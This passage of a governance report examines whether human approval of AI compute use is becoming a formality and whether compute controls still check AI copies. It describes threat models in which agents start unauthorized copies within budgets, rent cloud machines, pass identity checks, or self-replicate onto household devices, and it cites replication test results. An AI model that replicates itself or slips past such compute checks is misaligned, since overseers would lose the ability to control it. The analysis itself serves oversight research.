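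In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003), Ganek and Corbi explained that IBM planned to automate the management of computer systems because they had become too complex for people to manage and operators' mistakes caused about 40 percent of outages. IBM described five levels of automation. At the third, software recommends an action and staff approve it, and at the fourth, software acts by itself. More than twenty years later, Google made almost the same distinction between its levels L2 and L3.

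The plan gave no dates for reaching these levels, so one can score its four aims only by how far they have come.

| IBM's aim | Position in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Systems optimize themselves | Schedulers and autoscalers do this without approval | Right |
| Systems configure themselves | Software sets up machines, but from files that engineers or agents write | Partly right |
| Systems heal themselves | Software handles routine faults, and people handle most unusual ones | Partly right |
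| Systems protect themselves | Software detects many break-ins, but people usually have to deal with them | Mostly wrong |

Wladawsky-Berger's prediction about computing power came true by 2009, when AWS introduced autoscaling for its cloud servers, though a person still set the maximum. *Autonomic Computing* (Kephart, 2011), an IBM researcher's talk on the program's first ten years, lists cloud computing among the trends nobody had anticipated. Kephart counted more than 8,000 papers and 200 patents, but few prototypes that combined several of IBM's aims. Research on how people would work with such systems had died out by 2006.

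Later forecasts are harder to score. APMdigest reported a Gartner prediction that 30 percent of enterprises would automate more than half of their network activities by 2026. To check it, someone would have to count network activities the way Gartner did.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, described month by month how AI might come to automate AI research. In February, the project's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to 75 percent. By November, however, the speedup AI gave to research at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario.

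These cases suggest that forecasters get the direction right more often than the date, and that most companies follow the leaders only after a long delay. Seven years after Google let AI control its cooling, few other data-center operators would do the same. Forecasts for most large organizations should therefore have later dates than forecasts for the first adopters.

### What could bring approval back

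Companies most reliably bring back human approval after an outage. Amazon added peer review after the failure that involved Kiro. But people forget the outage while the reviews keep taking time, and some of the measures Amazon took after its March outages were temporary from the start. A major outage would probably delay automation of the system that failed by months or a few years, with a smaller effect on the automation of other systems.

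Legal liability could encourage companies to keep human approval or to limit it. A company that loses a customer's data may find it easier to defend itself in court if a named person approved the change. The customer's lawyer could then cite Anthropic's study, in which software stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. If courts came to see clicking "approve" as inadequate care, companies would have a reason to adopt automated checks and keep human approval only for decisions that people actually examine.

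An insurer that covers losses from AI agents could require human approval for any action that might cost more than $1 million. If claims were just as common with approval as without it, the insurer would do better to require spending limits and tested backups instead. It takes years to collect enough claims data to find out.

The biggest AI companies will be audited first. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary accord with the White House on AI safety. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31 each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is supposed to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to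 review compliance.

None of these deadlines requires a person to approve individual requests, and the auditors have no set date to finish. The standards could still lead companies to restore sign-off for a few decisions, such as giving an agent administrator credentials. The accord would have more force as law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering making it one.

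The quality of the audits also matters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question even though Desai's company sells AI assessments. If auditors only check that each change has an approver's name beside it, they will encourage companies to collect names. Planting bad requests and counting how many the approvers refuse would give companies a reason to make the reviews work.

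### Estimates for six kinds of decision

The dates and probabilities below are this report's own estimates. Each probability is the chance that sign-off becomes a formality, as defined above, within the range of years given. A large allocation means at least 1,000 GPUs for at least a month. The smallest such allocation would cost about $3 million at A100 rental prices.

| Decision | Has it happened? | Estimate | What would prove it wrong |
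|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a single cloud machine | Yes | 2009–2020, 95% | Providers' records show that people individually approved most launches in 2020 |
| Routine production changes | At some companies | 2027–2029, 70% | At the end of 2029, people still approve most of these changes and refuse at least one in ten planted bad ones |
| Critical production changes | Not in general | 2028–2033, 50% | The same result for critical changes at the end of 2033 |
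| Experiments on laboratory clusters | Probably at some companies | 2026–2028, 85% | At the end of 2028, auditors find that people at most leading AI companies still review most experiments before they start, and refuse at least one in ten planted bad ones |
| Large processor allocations | No | 2028–2035, 40% | At the end of 2035, managers still approve most allocations and refuse at least one in ten planted bad proposals |
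| Changes to the rules | For some quotas, but not for most written rules | 2028–2033, 50% | At the end of 2033, people still approve most changes that loosen a limit and refuse at least one in ten planted bad ones |

An estimate would also be wrong if the change came before its range began. If the probabilities are about right, four of the six should come true.

For single cloud machines, the only real doubt is when sign-off became a formality, because providers don't publish how many launches a person approved, and many companies kept their own ticket systems for years after autoscaling arrived.

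If Gartner is right about 2028, sign-off on routine production changes will become a formality within the forecast range. The range includes an extra year because many projects in Gartner's survey failed. The best evidence for a later date is the study in which 400 people reviewing AI-written code still withheld approval more often than not.

Google still requires an engineer to approve critical production changes, and Anthropic still advises people to review them. Companies will probably keep the requirement on paper for a long time, because such changes are too rare to prove an agent safe. The reviews are more likely to become a formality than to be dropped. At some British financial companies, approval boards had already stopped rejecting anything in 2019.

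In experiments on laboratory clusters, the last person involved is the researcher who decides to submit a job, and some researchers now let agents decide overnight. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher falls within the range, and the AI Futures Project expects one sooner. The main reason for doubt is that a serious incident or an agreement among the companies to slow down could bring back review.

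Managers compete for large allocations of GPUs, so they have rivals who will point out a bad decision. This is a strong reason to expect people to keep deciding. But executives who receive complete plans from an AI system, and see them work for several years, may stop questioning them. If AI can do all white-collar work before 2028, a 40 percent chance that sign-off becomes a formality is probably too low.

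**Changes to the rules.** Software already raises some cloud quotas. Sign-off on written rules will take longer to become a formality, because companies usually let only a few administrators change them. People can be careless when nobody has to approve the rules they write. About 5 percent of Claude Code users allowed every shell command. An administrator who gets 50 proposed rule changes a day from an agent may not be much more careful.

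## What automation leaves of compute as a check on AI copies

If sign-off on individual launches is already a formality, people no longer limit AI copies by refusing them one at a time. The check then depends on how well people control computing power through earlier decisions, such as budgets and quotas, and how well they can take machines away later. How much protection this gives depends on how a copy gets started.

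### Three copies and the last person to decide

Suppose a company runs its customer-service model on four machines with eight GPUs each, one copy per machine. Demand rises one evening, and the autoscaler starts a fifth copy. An engineer made the last human decision months earlier, by setting the maximum at ten machines. The engineer knew which model would run, roughly what each copy would cost and how many there could be, but not who would use them. An autoscaler responds to load the same way whether it comes from customers or from other AI agents, so an agent can cause more copies to start by sending the model more work. As long as no agent can raise the maximum, the check still holds fairly well here, because the company chose the model and there can't be more than ten copies.

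In the second case, a researcher at an AI laboratory asks an agent to find out why a model answers legal questions badly, and goes home. The agent loads three copies of the model with different settings, and the scheduler starts them because the team has spare GPUs. The last human decision was to assign the task. The researcher knew the question and probably which models the agent could use, but not that it would start three copies or how long they would run, and the manager who gave the team its GPUs knew even less.

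The laboratory still owns the machines, so people control them in one sense. But the check also assumes that people would refuse machines to copies they don't want, and here nobody had the chance to refuse. METR found that agents with this kind of access could plausibly start small rogue deployments. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that models used inside AI companies may be riskier than released ones, because without good security they can more easily reach private code and their own weights.

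In the third case, a small firm lets an agent manage its cloud account. The agent rents an eight-GPU machine and loads a model that anyone can download. The last human decision at the firm was to give the agent a credential, made by someone who knew the spending limit. The last one at the provider may have been a reviewer's decision to raise the quota, based on the firm's payment record and stated purpose. If software raised the quota, nobody at the provider made a decision about this customer. If an agent could open and pay for its own account, there might be no human decision on either side, even without a stolen account.

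### One copy compared with a training run

A training run is much easier to control than a copy because it is so much larger. The table compares Meta's 54 days of Llama 3 training, counting all 16,384 GPUs, with 54 days of serving one copy of a 250-billion-parameter model. It assumes ten kilowatts per eight-GPU machine and the rental price of eight-A100 machines.

| | One served copy | Training run |
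|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 16,384 |
| Power | 10 kilowatts | 20 megawatts |
| GPU-hours in 54 days | 10,368 | 21.2 million |
| Rent for 54 days | $42,000 | $87 million |

When the training run ends, the same GPUs can serve 2,048 copies, or 16,384 if the company instead serves a 30-billion-parameter model, which fits on one GPU.

The difference is larger still if one counts calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), while running the finished model takes about two. A model with *N* parameters, trained on *D* tokens, therefore has to process

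6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D*

tokens before one copy has used as much computation as the training did. If *D* is 15 trillion and the copy processes 1,000 tokens a second, this takes about 1,400 years.

A government that wants to find training runs can look for a few very large users of GPUs. To find one extra copy of an AI, it would have to examine almost every machine with eight GPUs, and many smaller ones.

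### The case that the check survives

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to control than the data and algorithms used in AI. Large clusters are hard to hide, the owner of a chip can keep other people from using it, and anyone with access can count the chips. A GPU also can't be copied the way a thief can copy a model's weights in minutes. Few companies can make the chips. In 2024, TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips using machines that only ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center GPUs.

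Heim, Fist and colleagues point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers already record which hardware each customer rents and for how long, because they need this for billing. Customers can give a false name, but they would find it difficult or impossible to falsify these billing records. Providers can also cut off an account, and routinely do. The paper compares them to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and stop illegal payments.

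Large training runs are especially recognizable. Heim and colleagues expected a leading model's run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with characteristic traffic between the machines and little contact with the internet. They interviewed six commercial providers and found that many already collect such data to improve their services. In research on a smaller cluster, software distinguished jobs using ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Software at a real provider might do worse because customers use more varied hardware and some may disguise their work. But if only 20 customers had clusters large enough to matter, a 5 percent error rate would mean about one mistake, and staff could phone the customer.

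People have considerable influence over which models exist to be copied, because producing an original takes months and tens of millions of dollars, and executives can decide against it. This seriously hinders the evolution Hendrycks describes, which needs new variants as well as more copies. It doesn't prevent that evolution, because people can alter a finished model at little cost. Sastry and colleagues note that such changes can make a model less safe.

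An AI copy also needs power and a machine for every hour it runs, so it stops when a manager cancels the contract or the provider suspends the account. The company's budget and the site's electricity supply limit the number of copies, even if nobody reviews the launches. In its strongest form, the compute-based check needs people who set these limits and can shut the machines down, but it doesn't need them to approve each decision.

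### The case that it fails

A budget total doesn't identify which copies people would want to refuse. Suppose a budget covers 100 copies of the 250-billion-parameter model and the company needs 80. An agent could start 20 more for about $15,700 a day without exceeding the budget. The manager who approved it might well have refused those 20, but the scheduler doesn't need further approval to run them.

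Sastry and colleagues largely concede the point about small numbers of copies, writing that a single copy needs so little computing power that finding the computer it runs on would be "extremely difficult". Engineers can often shrink a model to run on cheaper hardware, which makes the search harder. Partly for this reason, Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating the development of the most powerful models as well as their use. To protect privacy, they also recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls, which would exempt most individual copies.

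Heim and colleagues think a cloud provider could probably recognize a customer who is running a model on a large scale, partly because serving users requires constant internet traffic. But the provider normally can't see the customer's code or data, so it doesn't know which model is running. It can shut down an account, but it can't find and stop one particular model across all its customers' machines. Heim and colleagues expect that this may become possible with more technical work, and suggest using it against an AI system that spreads by itself from machine to machine, like a computer worm.

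The 5 percent error rate that is tolerable for 20 large customers would also be too high for small ones. A provider that classified 100,000 small GPU jobs a day would get about 5,000 of them wrong, and no staff could phone that many customers.

The number of machines doesn't determine the number of agents, because one served copy of a model can work on many tasks at once. If a copy can handle 50 tasks, an agent running on it can start 49 helpers without requesting another GPU, and a company that counts only machines won't notice them. Machines still limit the total work the agents can do, which may matter more than the number of agents.

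Dependence weakens the last resort, which is shutting everything down. Suppose a company serves 500 copies and suspects that a few are running without permission, but can't tell which. If *p* is the chance that the suspicion is right, *H* the harm that a shutdown would prevent and *S* the cost of the shutdown, then stopping all of them pays only if

*pH* > *S*.

If a shutdown costs $5 million in lost business and the chance of harm is 1 percent, the harm has to exceed $500 million for the shutdown to be worthwhile. The cost of a shutdown, *S*, rises as the company hands more work to the model, particularly once the company no longer employs people who could do the work by hand.

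The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how users of Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions, reacted to an outage. Posts on an online forum for these users rose from about 33 an hour to more than 30 times that. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or poor sleep, though these were the people most motivated to post. Such complaints don't prevent a company from shutting down a service, but they give its managers a reason to wait for better evidence, and the unauthorized copies keep running while they wait.

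The two arguments are compatible, because people can control how much computing power AI systems use in total and still have little control over which copies use it. Controlling the total gives some reassurance to a company that fears a takeover by very large numbers of copies, but not if a dozen copies could do serious damage.

### Whether an AI system can rent its own machines

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested whether models have the skills to spread without human help. Its RepliBench test has 20 evaluations, which cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it running there. In some tasks, the model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider or pass the identity checks that financial services require.

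On 11 of the evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time by summer 2025. The five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. Sign-up and payment checks apply at the early stages, where the models did well, so they may not be reliable safeguards. Identity checks were more of an obstacle, at least in April 2025, when the institute's original RepliBench paper reported that models could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled to pass such checks. The institute grouped its later results by stage, so they don't show whether models had become better at passing identity checks by the summer.

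The tasks simplify what a model would have to do in reality, and a real attempt would have to succeed at every stage without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60 percent chance of succeeding at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. Raising the chance to 90 percent per stage would increase that to 66 percent, so moderate progress on each stage can greatly improve the overall chance of success. In 2025, the institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence that any had tried to copy itself spontaneously.

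Other tests have left out some of the hardest parts of self-replication. *SOCK* (2025), a paper that proposes a standard test, points out that earlier experiments often ignored whether the copy would keep running, and that they gave too little attention to practical limits such as the need to pay for computing power. A model that copies itself onto a free laboratory machine hasn't shown that it can raise $787 a day for rent.

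In October 2026, Anthropic reported on simplified replication tests from which it had removed some security steps. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) says that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in these tests. This is a clear advance on the results of 2025, when models struggled with the later stages. But it isn't a RepliBench score, and the UK institute does not appear to have published RepliBench results for models released since then.

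Anthropic also warned that much smaller models, which are cheap and freely available, may be months away from spreading by themselves across devices such as smart TVs and ovens, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down".

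A model with one billion parameters, compressed to one byte each, takes up one gigabyte, which some household devices can hold. A copy on a television would need no cloud account or quota, so it would avoid every step, from opening an account to starting a machine, at which a request could be refused. The television's owner might never notice the electricity it used.

Sastry and colleagues gave two reasons in 2024 not to worry much about small devices. First, they expected such devices to be unsuitable for the most powerful models. This is still a good argument, because a one-gigabyte model can do far less than a 500-gigabyte one. Second, they expected that no single actor could control most of the devices, because they have so many owners, though a model that spreads by itself might be an exception. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the warning, because it sells access to its own models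 and competes with developers who give theirs away. But the prediction is easy to check, since it concerns the next few months.

### Which customers cloud providers must identify

The United States has no general rule requiring cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed one for foreign customers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (BIS, 2024). The proposal would also have required providers to tell the government when foreign customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*.

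President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025. The proposal had not become law by that March, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. BIS does not appear to have finalized it since. Even if finalized, it would have required reports on training by foreigners, but not on an ordinary copy serving users.

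The government has instead attached identity checks to particular deals and exports. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes customer checks that the government negotiated country by country or case by case. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register let companies export certain chips to China only if the recipient screened its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use.

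The newest US rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop foreign companies from using data centers in other countries to get around chip controls (BIS, 2026). It covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in a place under a US arms embargo, such as China. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center that it knows will provide such companies with "significant" computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that already provide this computing power have 90 days to get a license. In practice, operators will have to find out where their large customers' parent companies are based.

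"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 machines with eight each. A data center could serve about 95 copies of the 250-billion-parameter model for Chinese companies before the new control applied. The control sets no limit on copies for customers from most other countries. That is reasonable for a rule about competition with China, but the rule does little to limit AI copies in general.

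The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would add a voluntary scheme through which providers could tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026).

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates companies that develop or use AI systems, not those that rent out machines. Heim and colleagues describe a separate EU rule that requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use, data traffic and temperature settings. About 50 machines with eight H100s each would reach that threshold, at ten kilowatts per machine. A government could learn from such a report that a site had grown, but not what ran there or for whom.

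Identity checks would help most with the third copy, the one in a rented account, especially if an agent had tried to open the account under a false name. They would not help with the first two, because an autoscaler adds machines to an account that the provider has already checked, and a laboratory that owns its data center has no outside provider to check anything. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover companies' own data centers too, but only for very large workloads. The three copies that the researcher's agent started overnight use 24 GPUs, so they would still go unreported.
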